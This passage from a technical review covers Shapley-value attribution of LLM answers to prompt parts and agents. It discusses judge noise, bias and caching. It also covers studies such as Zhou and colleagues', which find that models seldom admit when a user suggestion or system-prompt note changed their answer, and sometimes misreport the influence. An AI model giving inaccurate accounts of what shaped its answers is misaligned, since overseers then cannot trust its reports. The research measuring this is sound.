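Itemised grading divides the judgment into small yes-or-no questions, while holistic grading gives one overall verdict. (A holistic judge that assigns credit to the parts of a prompt is doing a different job.) Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested which is more accurate. The judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to label the candidate as supported, partially supported or unsupported. Zhang compared four prompts with equally detailed instructions:

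- List the claims in the candidate and check each against the reference.
- Judge the candidate as a whole for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without listing claims.
- List the claims in the reference and check whether the candidate covers each.
- List and check the claims in both.

Each of three question sets supplied 400 candidate answers, of which 200 were exact copies of the reference answer. In TruthfulQA, the other 200 were wrong answers, usually common misconceptions. In ASQA and QAMPARI, the other 200 contained only the first half of the expected answers. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among three judges: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite.

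| Grading method | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the candidate's claims | 96.3–97.8% | 55.0–77.8% | 92.8–97.5% |
| One overall judgment | 93.0–97.0% | 69.8–85.0% | 99.3–99.8% |
| List the reference's claims | 95.5–98.5% | 86.8–97.5% | 99.5–99.8% |
| List both | 96.8–98.0% | 75.5–90.0% | 98.3–99.3% |

Grading by listing the candidate answer's claims works badly on ASQA because an incomplete answer may contain nothing false. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of the incomplete answers as partial when it graded this way. Listing the reference answer's claims shows the judge what might be missing, although on ASQA this used 28% to 29% more tokens than an overall judgment.

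This matters for attribution because removing a note often makes the answer less complete without making it false. A judge that overlooks omissions would give the shorter answer the same score as the full one, and the removed note would get no credit. HealthBench's positive criteria avoid much of this problem because they list what a good answer should contain.

However, Zhang's accuracies depend on treating incomplete answers as only partially supported. Zhang relabelled 60 of the candidates by hand and accepted nine incomplete ASQA answers as supported because what they did say was correct. Under the new labels, listing the candidate's claims gave 54 or 55 correct verdicts, an overall judgment gave 52 or 53, and listing the reference's claims gave 50 to 52. These differences are tiny and one person supplied the labels, but the reversal makes sense because omissions no longer count against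 those nine answers.

Itemised grading can also be too strict if a single failure rejects an answer. Asgari and colleagues applied ten checks to answers that human annotators had judged faithful to their sources. When an answer needed a yes on every check, 41% passed, compared with 75% when the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave an overall verdict. A weighted sum is less sensitive to a single failure, because an answer that fails one criterion loses only that criterion's points.

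### Rejudging: new answers or recombined texts

Scoring the original answer gives v for the full prompt only. Shapley values need a score for every combination of parts, and researchers get these scores by rejudging. Patel and colleagues do this with new answers:

1. Give the model the question and one subset of the documents, and have it write an answer.
2. Have a judge score that answer from 0 to 1.
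3. Subtract the score of the answer written without any documents, so that the empty set has a value of zero.
4. Repeat for every subset and calculate the Shapley values.

With six documents per question, this takes 64 answers and 64 judgments. The subtraction lowers every value by the same amount, so it does not change any document's credit.

The judge's instructions affect how much credit a document gets. Patel and colleagues tell their judge to prefer correct answers based on evidence to correct guesses. Suppose a model answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany whether or not it is given a document that confirms this. A judge that grades only correctness would give the document no credit, but theirs might give it some. Wording can still affect the score when the judge grades quality. Patel and colleagues report two answers that people would read as equivalent but that their judge scored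 0.3 and 1.0 on average. Such instability can disturb the whole reference attribution.

In an experiment by Jiang and colleagues, three agents independently write about different aspects of a medical question. The researchers join the texts in all seven non-empty combinations, without rerunning the agents, and have a judge score each combination against the HealthBench rubric. With about 14 criteria per case, this takes about 96 calls to the judge.

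One criterion in the experiment gives 7 points for recognising a possible case of leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease. Two of the agents mention it, so any combination that includes either of them earns the points. Shapley's rule gives these two agents 3.5 points each and the third agent nothing. Another criterion deducts 9 points for failing to clearly oppose cannabinoid patches. All three agents fail to do so, alone and together, so each gets −3 points.

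That last result depends on giving the empty combination a value of zero. An empty text also fails to oppose the patches, so a judge that graded it literally would deduct the 9 points too. Then no agent would change the score, and all three would get zero for this criterion. The calculation needs a baseline, even if judging an empty text may seem silly. When the model writes new answers instead, it can provide a baseline by responding to a prompt without documents.

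Recombining texts doesn't show how the model would have reacted if a part had been missing. This matters little in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, because the agents do not read each other's work. In a chain of agents, a later agent might fill the gap, or make a mistake because it lacks information it needed. Jiang and colleagues count these changes as a drawback of rerunning, since they add cost and random variation. But the changes are also part of the effect of removing an agent, so an estimate of what would happen without that agent needs to include them.

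The difference is larger for the parts of a prompt. A researcher could join the doctor's notes in different combinations and have a judge score the notes themselves. If the model had ignored note C and recommended the full dose, the judge would still find the patient-specific advice in the notes and give C credit. The scores would measure what the notes contain, which is closer to support than to use or counterfactual effect. They could also miss C's role in preventing an overdose. Adding C to the prompt can change the recommendation from the full dose to half when the model writes a new answer, but adding C to a fixed text that recommends the full dose leaves that recommendation in place.

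### Giving the judge a reference answer

When the dataset includes a correct answer, Patel and colleagues show it to the judge that scores the new answers. The judge then assesses whether each new answer means the same as this reference answer, so it relies less on its own knowledge of the subject. They use the reference answer for the exact Shapley values and for the methods that estimate them from fewer subsets, but not for MaxShapley, their more efficient method with its own value function. Some disagreement between MaxShapley and the exact values may therefore come from this difference in information.

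A reference answer also changes what the scores explain. Patel and colleagues want to credit the documents that contributed to the answer the user saw. If that answer is wrong, a judge given the correct one will assign little or negative credit to the document that caused the mistake. This suits a search engine that pays publishers for useful pages, but not an engineer looking for the source of an error.

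The reference has to be complete as well. When Zhang shortened the references for a small set of ASQA questions, grading accuracy fell by 20 to 24 percentage points, whether the judge assessed the answer as a whole or listed its claims. Replacing the reference with one from another example changed 34% to 50% of the verdicts. On TruthfulQA the same replacement changed at most 5%, perhaps because the judges could already identify the misconceptions. They still needed some reference text, because accuracy on TruthfulQA fell to between 55% and 75% when the reference was only the word "missing".

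### Shapley values for the criteria themselves

Asgari and colleagues use Shapley values to divide responsibility among the checks in a rubric, rather than among parts of a prompt. They keep the answer fixed and ask which checks caused it to fail. Suppose an answer passes only if it meets every check, and let F be the set of checks that it fails. A shorter checklist S will also reject the answer if it includes any check from F:

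v(S) = 1 if S contains at least one check from F, and 0 otherwise

The Shapley value of each check in F is 1/|F|, where |F| is the number of failed checks, and every other check gets zero. This is because, when checks are added to an empty list in a random order, the verdict switches to "fail" when the first check from F joins, and each check in F is equally likely to be first. An answer that fails two checks therefore gives each of those two a value of 1/2, however many checks the full list contains.

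The exact calculation then takes very little compute, because the judge answers each check once and the stored answers are enough to work out the verdict of every shorter checklist. The method assumes that the judge's response to one check does not depend on which others are on the list. When Asgari and colleagues graded the same checks within shorter and longer lists, 2.1% to 3.5% of the responses changed, about as many as when they repeated the grading unchanged.

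Adding up a check's values over many answers shows how much the check helps reject bad answers and how often it wrongly rejects good ones. Asgari and colleagues used this method to study what happens when models revise their own rubrics. Of 186 checks the models deleted, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only 2 had contributed to rejecting a correct report.

None of this shows which part of a prompt mattered. If an answer to the doctor fails one check on the dose and another on side effects, each check gets half of the responsibility, regardless of which notes were in the prompt. The same arithmetic applies to prompt parts when any one of them is enough to meet a criterion, which is why notes A and B split the 4 points for the standard dose equally. But whether either note would have been enough can't be learned from the stored verdicts on one answer. It requires generating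 new answers from prompts with notes removed.

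## How much do random answers and unstable judges disturb the reference?

The dosing table gives one score for each combination of notes. But a second run of the model on notes A and C might leave out the half dose, and a judge might score the same answer differently on a second reading. Both kinds of noise affect the Shapley values that serve as the reference.

Suppose the quality of the model's answers to one reduced prompt has variance g², and the judge's marks for any one answer have variance j². If the two are independent, a single score has variance s² = g² + j². Averaging over k new answers, each judged r times, reduces this to g²/k + j²/(kr). Judging the same answer more times therefore reduces only the second term, while each extra answer reduces both.

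Patel and colleagues have a judge score newly generated answers, so their results contain noise from both the answers and the judge. Jiang and colleagues recombine existing texts, which leaves only the noise from the judge. Using the probability of the original answer avoids both sampling and judging, although *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 still vary significantly between runs.

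Many researchers try to remove the noise by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to 0. The model then always picks the most probable token, but a hosted model's answers can still vary between runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several users' requests together, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, a different order can give a slightly different sum. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that when two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The rest of the answer then continues from a different token.

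### Reusing answers or drawing new ones

Shapley's formula uses the same score several times. For example, the score for note A alone counts towards A's credit and against B's and C's. A program can store that score and reuse it, which is called caching, or run the model again each time. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) work out which of Shapley's axioms hold under each choice. They also consider leave-one-out and a sliding window, which calculates Shapley values for a few neighbouring parts at a time while keeping all the other parts in the prompt. Each part's final score is the average of its Shapley values over the windows that contain it.

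| Variant | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Model calls for 10 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer every time | No | Yes | Yes | 10,240 |
| Cached answers | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1,024 |
| Sliding window of 3 parts | No | No | Yes | 64 at most, with reuse |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | 11 |

Efficiency fails without caching because scores that should cancel no longer do. If note A alone scores 4 when the program calculates A's share, but 5 when it calculates B's and C's, the three shares add up to 9.67 instead of 10.

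The sliding window has a different problem that appears even without noise. With windows of two notes, A shares a window only with B, while B shares one with A and another with C. The scores are 5 for A, 2.5 for B and 6 for C. They add up to 13.5, and A gets twice as much as B although the two notes contain the same information.

The "yes" entries for symmetry and the null player are weaker guarantees than they seem. Naudot and colleagues prove that two parts get equal credit if their measured effects are equal in every comparison, but with noisy scores, two identical notes will hardly ever have equal measured effects. Caching doesn't change this. If note A alone happens to score 5 and every other score is as in the table, the cached values are 3.33 for A, 2.83 for B and 3.83 for C. These values satisfy all the axioms for the stored scores, but they give A and B unequal credit.

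Naudot and colleagues compared the variants by giving GPT-4.1 mini lists of 4 to 10 symptoms and asking for the most likely disease. Each symptom was a part, and the value was the similarity between the new answer and the original one. They ran the model at temperature 0.2, and again at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed as a further comparison. Their reference was the Shapley values from the variant that draws a new answer every time. The cached values stayed similar to this reference for every number of symptoms. Leave-one-out fluctuated a good deal, and a window of three symptoms fell between the two. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for both full calculations, and roughly linearly for the window and leave-one-out.

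The uncached values are an odd gold standard, since they are themselves one noisy draw. Each part's formula uses every subset only once, so caching changes neither the expected value nor the variance of a part's credit. Differences between the full calculations with and without caching therefore come from noise, and with ten parts, caching needs a tenth of the calls.

Naudot and colleagues warn that caching can make a model look more predictable than it is, and say that averaging several answers for each subset makes the credit more stable without restoring efficiency. That is true if the program draws a new average for each score, but if it stores and reuses the average, the shares add up exactly. For the three notes, drawing a new answer every time takes 24 calls. Those calls could instead collect three answers to each of the eight prompts. Storing and reusing the averages would then cut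 the variance of every Shapley value to a third and satisfy efficiency.

### How often judges change their verdicts

To check the consistency of their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Jiang and colleagues had it apply 206 criteria from 15 medical cases three times at temperature 0. On the combined text of all three agents, the judge split 2 to 1 on 11 criteria, or 5.34%. But the Shapley calculation also uses verdicts on the other six combinations of agents, and the judge split on at least one combination for 46 criteria, or 22.33%. The share of criteria with a split varied widely between cases, from none of 13 in one case to 8 of 14 in another.

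One disputed criterion requires an answer to give the compression depth as 2 to 2.4 inches (5–6 cm). The answer says at least 5 cm but not more than 6 cm. The judge accepted this in two runs and rejected it in one, although the ranges are the same. Other splits are easier to understand, such as whether a general mention of chronic disease satisfies a criterion about mentioning HIV and chronic kidney disease.

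Jiang and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to vague criteria, penalties that depend on whether something counts as a violation, and extra text that changes the context of a verdict. The compression example suggests that some inconsistency remains even when none of these applies.

Other judges have ranged from steadier to much less steady. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical scores in 94% of cases over three runs at temperature 0. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 gave each of 60 essays a mark out of 20 six times at temperature 0, and only about 10% of the essays got the same mark every time. Two companies hosted the model for these runs, which may explain some of the variation. A mark out of 20 also leaves more room for small differences than a yes-or-no verdict.

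*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that two small GPT models at temperature 1 changed their choice between two responses about 14% of the time. The average is again misleading, because many of the 29 questions produced no changes, while each judge had eight questions with a rate above 20%.

### How the noise spreads

For three notes, with the score of the empty prompt fixed at 0, collecting the terms of Shapley's formula gives

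φ_A = ⅓v(A) − ⅙v(B) − ⅙v(C) + ⅙v(A,B) + ⅙v(A,C) − ⅓v(B,C) + ⅓v(A,B,C)

Suppose every score has an independent error with variance s². The variance of a weighted sum is the sum of the squared weights times s², so

Var(φ_A) = [3 × (1/3)² + 4 × (1/6)²] s² = 4s²/9

Leave-one-out uses only v(A,B,C) − v(B,C), so its variance is s² + s² = 2s², which is 4.5 times the Shapley value's variance. If the scores v are typically off by 1 mark, a Shapley value is typically off by 0.67 marks and a leave-one-out score by 1.41.

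Lower variance doesn't guarantee a more reliable ranking, because the gap between the parts matters too. Note C's Shapley value is only 1 mark above note A's, and the difference between them has a variance of s². With normally distributed errors of about 1 mark, A would rank above C 16% of the time. Leave-one-out puts C 6 marks above A, so its larger errors would almost never reverse the order.

Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, prove more generally that Shapley values tolerate a larger disturbance to the scores than leave-one-out does before the order of two parts can reverse. Their proof considers pairs in which one part is better than the other, on average, for every number of other parts present. The notes don't meet this condition, since A is worth more than C when each is alone but less than C when B is present.

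Wang and Jia studied the value of training examples, where the noise comes from retraining the model. Across five runs on a set of images, the average correlation between rankings was about 0.001 for leave-one-out and about 0.038 for Shapley values, so an example's rank in one run was almost no help in predicting its rank in the next. Rankings of prompt parts should usually be more stable, because one document can change an answer far more than one image changes a trained model.

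Noise remains a problem with more parts, even though the calculation then averages over many more scores. Going from three parts to ten reduces the typical error of a Shapley value from 0.67s to 0.19s, but it also reduces the average share of 10 marks from 3.3 to 1. When s is 1 mark, the error is therefore still about a fifth of the average share. It stays this large because Shapley's formula gives so much weight to a few scores, such as the score of the full prompt. The Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets equally, has a typical error of only 0.06s with ten parts. Wang and Jia show that it tolerates more noise than any other rule that satisfies the axioms apart from efficiency.

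All these figures assume that the errors are independent. They aren't if the judge misreads a phrase that note A contributes and deducts a mark from every answer containing it. A's Shapley value then falls by the whole mark, because none of the error cancels. If the size of that deduction has variance s², A's Shapley value also has variance s², rather than the 4s²/9 it would have with independent errors.

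A judge that takes a mark off every answer causes less trouble. The deduction cancels out if it also applies to the empty prompt. If the researcher has fixed the empty prompt's score at 0, each note's Shapley value falls by only a third of a mark.

Jiang and colleagues' figures give some reason to expect errors shared across combinations. If each of the seven combinations had an independent 5.34% chance of a split, about 32% of criteria would have at least one, but the observed share was 22.33%. The same vague criteria may cause splits in several combinations, although smaller combinations might also produce fewer splits. The errors also differ in size. A criterion worth 10 points that the judge accepts two times out of three has a typical error of 4.7 points, while most criteria contribute none.

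### Mistakes that repeat judging misses

A judge can give an answer the same score every time and still be wrong. Patel and colleagues report two equivalent answers, which both say that Connie May Fowler was a memoirist and name the same two memoirs. The main difference is that the first says the source states that she wrote memoirs, while the second says the source describes her as a "memoirist". Their judge scored the first answer 0.3 in all ten runs and the second 1.0 in all ten.

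The model wrote the low-scoring answer from four relevant sources and the high-scoring one after receiving an extra, irrelevant source. The Shapley calculation would record a gain of 0.7 for a source that contributed nothing. With six sources, as in the experiments, this comparison has a weight of 1/30, so it would add only 0.023 to the irrelevant source's credit. But each source's credit depends on 32 such comparisons, and any of them could contain a similar accident. Having the model write more answers might help, because their wording would vary, but rejudging these two wouldn't, because the judge's scores for them never changed.

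The order of the sources also matters. Patel and colleagues used Claude Haiku 3.5 to calculate credit with MaxShapley, their less computationally demanding method, on 30 questions with exactly two relevant sources each. They measured the overlap between the sources with the most credit and those that people had marked as relevant, where 1 is a perfect match. The overlap was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random. They now shuffle the sources before each call. Shuffling turns a steady advantage for certain documents into random error, which averaging can reduce, but the judge's bias toward early sources remains.

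Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, show that a repeatability check can easily miss this kind of bias. They tested 21 judges at temperature 0 on choosing the better of two responses. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B both had a repeat reliability above 0.95, where 1 means complete agreement with themselves. A judge that always chose the first response would score 1. Both models chose the response in one position far too often, missing an even split by 12.5 and 19.2 percentage points respectively.

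In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested whether the verdict changes when the answer does, which is closer to what a Shapley calculation needs. They took HealthBench conversations and one criterion for each. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response to meet the criterion and another to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged both. The procedure yielded 493 usable pairs.

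| Verdicts on the two responses | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on both | 186 | 37.7% |
| Wrong on both | 88 | 17.8% |
| "Met" for both | 107 | 21.7% |
| "Violated" for both | 112 | 22.7% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each response would get 25% in every row. This judge does better, but not well enough to base a reference attribution on it. Some of the failures may be due to Mistral, since a 7-billion-parameter model won't always write a response that clearly meets or violates a medical criterion, although Bagaria and colleagues did inspect the pairs by hand. The judge is also small and old, so we can infer little from its result about the GPT-4.1 judge that Agnoli and colleagues checked against physicians.

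The test is still worth copying, because repeat judging can't detect a verdict that is the same for every combination of agents. If that verdict is "met", the agents split the points equally whatever they wrote, just as they split the penalty for the cannabinoid patches. If it is "violated", no agent gets any points from a positive criterion.

### Averaging, voting and dropping criteria

Averaging is the most general remedy, but it takes many model calls and does not correct consistent mistakes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 judges score student essays repeatedly and found that averaging made a judge's scores more stable but did not bring them up to human accuracy. On essays marked out of 1,000, the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on average, although all 12 correlated with human marks about equally well. Moving to a newer version of a model shifted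 the scores by up to 133 points. A researcher who scores half the subsets before such an update and half after it could mistake the change of judge for the effect of a document.

A majority vote works well when the judge is usually right. If each verdict has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time. At an error rate of 45%, which is closer to a real borderline case, voting reduces the error only to 42.5%. If the judge is wrong 60% of the time, voting raises the error to 64.8%.

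Patel and colleagues deal with small errors by setting every credit score below 0.05 to zero and rescaling the rest, for every method except MaxShapley. This would remove the 0.023 from the memoirist example, but it would also remove a real contribution of that size. It mainly affects rankings, where even a score of 0.001 would otherwise rank above a score of 0.

Jiang and colleagues go further by taking a majority vote on each criterion and then dropping the criteria with 2-to-1 splits from their main analysis. They want to compare attribution methods, and reasonably don't want to penalize a method because the judge contradicted itself. But dropping these criteria makes the test easier than ordinary use. The criteria that split the judge tend to be vague or conditional, and vague or conditional criteria are also the hardest to attribute to an agent. A method that relies on an LLM to read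 the agents' texts will probably make more mistakes on them, and the main analysis leaves those mistakes out.

Someone who uses the method on a new case can't leave these criteria out so easily, because they are part of the answer's score and removing them means dividing up a different total. Finding them also takes three rounds of judging, while a method that needs less computation is meant to avoid even one round over all the combinations. Three rounds still miss some of them, because a judge that gets a criterion wrong 10% of the time will give three identical verdicts 73% of the time.

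It would be better to keep the disputed criteria and show how much depends on them. If two of three runs accept a criterion, the answer can receive two thirds of its points, so the score reflects the judge's uncertainty, which a vote would hide. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* describes a formal version of this idea, in which the value function is random and every Shapley value has a variance. Because Shapley values are additive, a researcher can also calculate one attribution for the criteria on which all runs agreed and another for the rest. The two add up to the credit for the whole score, and readers can see whether a method does well only on the criteria on which the runs agreed.

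## What happens when an LLM is simply asked which parts mattered?

An engineer who wants to know why the model recommended half the standard dose could skip the reduced prompts, show the case to an LLM and ask how much each note contributed. An LLM used this way is a holistic judge. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (2025) uses one for teams of agents. The judge gets the question, the final answer, each agent's output and a log of their messages, so it can see which agents changed their answers after reading the others'. It returns a contribution score for each agent, which the system uses to update its estimate of that agent's credibility. The system calculates Shapley values only when the agents don't communicate and no LLM is needed to combine their answers, because otherwise every subset of agents would need its own LLM call.

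Jiang and colleagues ask their judge what proportion of the result came from each agent, then scale the proportions so they add up to the score of the full answer. By their count, this takes 13.7 calls per case, the number needed to check one text against every criterion in its rubric, while exact Shapley values take about 96. With four agents, the two methods take 13.8 and 207 calls.

The scaling guarantees efficiency but none of Shapley's other axioms. It can also hide the harm an agent does. If one agent earns 7 points and another loses 7, the total is 0, so each agent's share is 0, although their Shapley values would be 7 and −7.

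### A prompt for the three notes

For the dosing example, the prompt could be as short as this:

> Below are a doctor's question, three notes (A, B and C) and a model's answer, which scored 10 out of 10. Divide the 10 marks among the notes according to how much each contributed to the answer. Return three numbers that add up to 10.

In an invented example, the judge gives 5 to A, 1 to B and 4 to C. C's score equals its Shapley value, but A's score is five times B's, even though A and B state the same dose.

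The most likely cause is reading order. The judge credits note A for the standard dose because it reads A first, and the fact is no longer new when it reads note B. Shapley's rule avoids this by averaging over all the orders. Note A might also get more credit because it carries a consultant's signature, or because the answer happens to repeat its wording. Swapping the two notes and asking again would help distinguish these causes. If the 5 moves to note B, the judge was crediting the first mention, and averaging the two replies gives 3, 3 and 4. If the 5 stays with note A, the judge is responding to something in its text.

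The reply isn't necessarily false, though, because the prompt uses the word "contributed" without giving a rule for dividing credit. If the model took the dose from note A and ignored note B, 5 and 1 describe its use of the notes better than 3 and 3 do. The judge can't tell from the text whether this happened, and removing notes wouldn't reveal it either. If the question were instead how many marks the answer would lose when each note is removed on its own, the only correct reply would be 0, 0 and 6.

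### Asking the model that wrote the answer

An outside judge has only the text. The model that wrote the answer might have more information, since it did the computation, but its explanation may not be based on that computation.

An LLM does seem to have some information about its own workings to draw on when it answers. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) trained models to predict several facts about how a target model works, including the effect of removing parts of its input. A model trained to explain itself did better than other models trained to explain it, even when the others were more capable.

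Without such training, the advantage is hard to find. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, showed OLMo-3-7B-Think its own reasoning and answer, and asked how much removing each segment of the prompt would change that answer. They compared its scores with the measured effects using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. OLMo reached 0.23 when asked in the same conversation and 0.17 in a new one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, given the same material, reached 0.67 and 0.69. Both are much stronger models than OLMo, so this doesn't show that outsiders have better access, but OLMo clearly didn't gain enough from judging its own answer to make up for being a weaker reader.

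### Does a model say when a hint changed its answer?

In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) compared models' reports of what information they used with what the models did when that information was missing. They gave models trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions, along with a user's suggestion such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." The model had to end its response with a line naming any information its answer depended on, or "none".

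To find out whether the suggestion had mattered, they asked the same question four more times without it:

- If the model gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present, and at most once in the four answers without it, they called the suggestion influential.
- If the model didn't give the suggested answer, or gave it at least three times in four without the suggestion, they called the suggestion non-influential.
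- If it gave the suggested answer with the suggestion present and exactly twice without it, they left the case out.

They scored the self-reports by balanced accuracy, which averages how often the model names an influential suggestion and how often it leaves out a non-influential one. A model scores 0.50 if it always names the suggestion or never names it.

In October 2026, eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Nine of them named an influential suggestion in 31% of cases or fewer, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 10%. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the influential suggestions, but also 65% of those that made no difference, so a user can learn very little from its statement.

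The wording of the request doesn't seem to be the main problem. Zhou and colleagues also gave three smaller open models a stricter instruction to name only information whose absence would have changed their answer. Balanced accuracy rose by 0.04 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and didn't improve for the other two.

### Training the final statement

Zhou and colleagues then used a method they call CREDIT to train models to make better statements. The model answers a question once with outside information (a user suggestion, a retrieved passage, a tool output or another AI's answer) and four times without it. Comparing the answers shows whether the information was influential. A program rewrites only the last line of the original response. If the information was influential, the new line names it and adds "I would not have given this answer without it". Otherwise, the line says "none". Finally, they fine-tune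 the model on the corrected responses.

The table gives balanced accuracy before and after training. The last column covers answers placed in the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message. The training included no examples with answers placed there.

| Model | User suggestions | System-prompt notes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 → 0.86 | 0.62 → 0.63 |
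| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.72 → 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 → 0.87 | 0.52 → 0.58 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 → 0.85 | 0.51 → 0.50 |

A trivial rule nearly matches the scores for user suggestions, which makes them less impressive. The rule is to name the suggestion whenever the answer matches it, and it scores 0.76 to 0.89 because a model rarely gives a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced it. The rule can't beat 0.50 on the harder cases, where the answer agrees with the suggestion. The trained models scored 0.74 to 0.82 on these cases, so they learned something beyond spotting agreement. A control run with shuffled labels stayed at 0.50, which rules out the format of the statement as the cause.

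The trained Qwen3-8B still sometimes misreports whether a user's suggestion affected its answer. Asked which character Patrick Duffy played in *Dallas*, it answers Bobby Ewing all four times without a suggestion. When a user suggests J.R. Ewing, it answers J.R. Ewing but reports that it relied on nothing. Asked how many houses a game of Monopoly contains, it answers 32 every time without a suggestion, but when a user suggests 32, it reports that it would not have given this answer otherwise.

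The failure on system-prompt notes is the most worrying result for anyone auditing a deployed product, where the developer's instructions may have determined the answer. In one test, a note in the system prompt plainly stated an answer to the user's question. The trained Qwen3-8B almost always followed the note, even when it was wrong, but named it in only 2% of the cases where it was influential. Adding system prompts to the list of things the model should name helped only slightly. Zhou and colleagues have not tried including such notes in the training, so the failure may be due to missing training examples rather than a limit of the method.

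Coverage matters elsewhere. A Qwen3-8B model trained only on user suggestions became worse at reporting tool outputs. Its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53 because it had learned to name either the user's suggestion or nothing.

CREDIT's labels also miss the influence of duplicated parts, as leave-one-out does. In the dosing example, a perfectly trained model's answer would list only note C as a part it relied on. That is correct under Zhou and colleagues' definition, but a doctor reading it would not learn that the standard dose came from the notes. Zhou and colleagues point out that parts which matter only jointly would need extra answers for combinations of parts.

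### Asking twice

A model may also give different ratings when someone repeats the request. The best figures on this come from a different task, predicting how people would answer a survey question from their answers to others. In *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models*, Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) had six open models rate each of the other questions from 0 to 100 for its importance to the prediction, and repeated this up to 100 times.

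Kendall's W measures how closely the resulting rankings agree. It is 1 when every run gives the same ranking and close to 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The models averaged between 0.25 and 0.5, which is poor, but three notes should be easier to rank consistently than the 207 to 582 questions in each survey. Most of those questions probably have little to do with any given target, so their order is close to arbitrary. The models also rated each question in a separate call, without seeing the others.

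The same experiment gives a more direct reason to distrust stated importance. The models predicted survey answers better when simple correlations in the data determined which facts about each person they received than when they chose the facts themselves, so they had not identified the facts that would help them most. However, they had only the wording of the questions to guide their choices, while the correlations came from thousands of people's answers.

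### Showing the model a counterfactual

A model's ratings can improve if it sees an example of what would have changed its decision. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, using reviews that GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B classified as positive or negative. In the basic method, the model classifies a review and lists the words that mattered most. In the main alternative, after classifying the review, the model edits it as little as possible to reverse the classification. If the edit works, the model sees both versions before listing the words.

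To score a list, Tan and colleagues masked the chosen words and asked the same model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment flipped. They then checked whether the classification changed. For GPT-4o on single sentences from film reviews, replacing one word changed the classification in 62% of cases with the basic method and 69% with the counterfactual. On short product reviews, both methods reached 69%. On long film reviews, where the model chose three words, they reached 44% and 46% respectively.

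The idea is sensible, but this is weak evidence that it helps. Each set had only 100 reviews, so 7 percentage points is seven reviews. For the product reviews, the counterfactual prompt also rules out stop words (common words like "the"), while the basic prompt doesn't. The test measures whether rewriting the chosen words can reverse the decision, which isn't quite the same as whether those words caused it. In an 11-word review, three freely chosen replacements can reverse almost any decision. Tan and colleagues compared their methods only with each other, so we don't know how well randomly chosen words would have done.

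### Training a model to forecast removals

Levy and colleagues go further and train a model on the measured effects of removing each segment, so that it can predict them for new prompts. They run the answering model ten times on the full prompt and ten times with each segment removed. The label for a segment s is

label(s) = (c_full − c_without s) / c_full, limited to the range from 0 to 1

where c_full is the share of runs on the full prompt that give the usual answer, and c_without s is the share that still give it after s is removed. If the answer appears in 9 of 10 runs with the segment and 3 of 10 without it, the label is (0.9 − 0.3)/0.9 = 0.67. They keep only prompts where at least 70% of the full runs agree, so that the labels don't mostly reflect random variation. The lower limit means that a segment arguing against the answer gets 0, the same as an irrelevant one.

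The forecaster starts as a copy of the answering model. It reads the prompt, the reasoning, the answer, and then the prompt again, and it scores each token in the second copy of the prompt. The prompt has to be repeated because these models read from left to right, so the forecaster hasn't yet seen the answer when it reads the first copy. The forecast for a segment is the average of its tokens' scores, converted to a number between 0 and 1.

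For OLMo, the forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the measured effects, slightly higher than GPT-5.4 (0.67) and Claude Opus 4.6 (0.69) reached without training. The lead was larger for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, at 0.65 against 0.42 and 0.52. Levy and colleagues estimate that the forecaster needs less than a ten-thousandth of the larger models' compute. Collecting the labels beforehand takes most of the compute. The test prompts had an average of 58 labelled segments each, which means about 590 runs per prompt.

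The forecaster also needs training on similar prompts. When Levy and colleagues trained it on two of their three datasets and tested it on the third, the correlations were 0.37, 0.45 and 0.65. After further training on the third dataset, they rose to 0.64, 0.66 and 0.85.

They present the results as evidence that a model's reasoning text carries information that ordinary reading misses. Their figures give this little support for removal effects, where leaving out only the reasoning lowered the correlation from 0.723 to 0.714. The forecaster seems to work out which segments matter mainly from the prompt and the answer.

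### What mattered and what ought to matter

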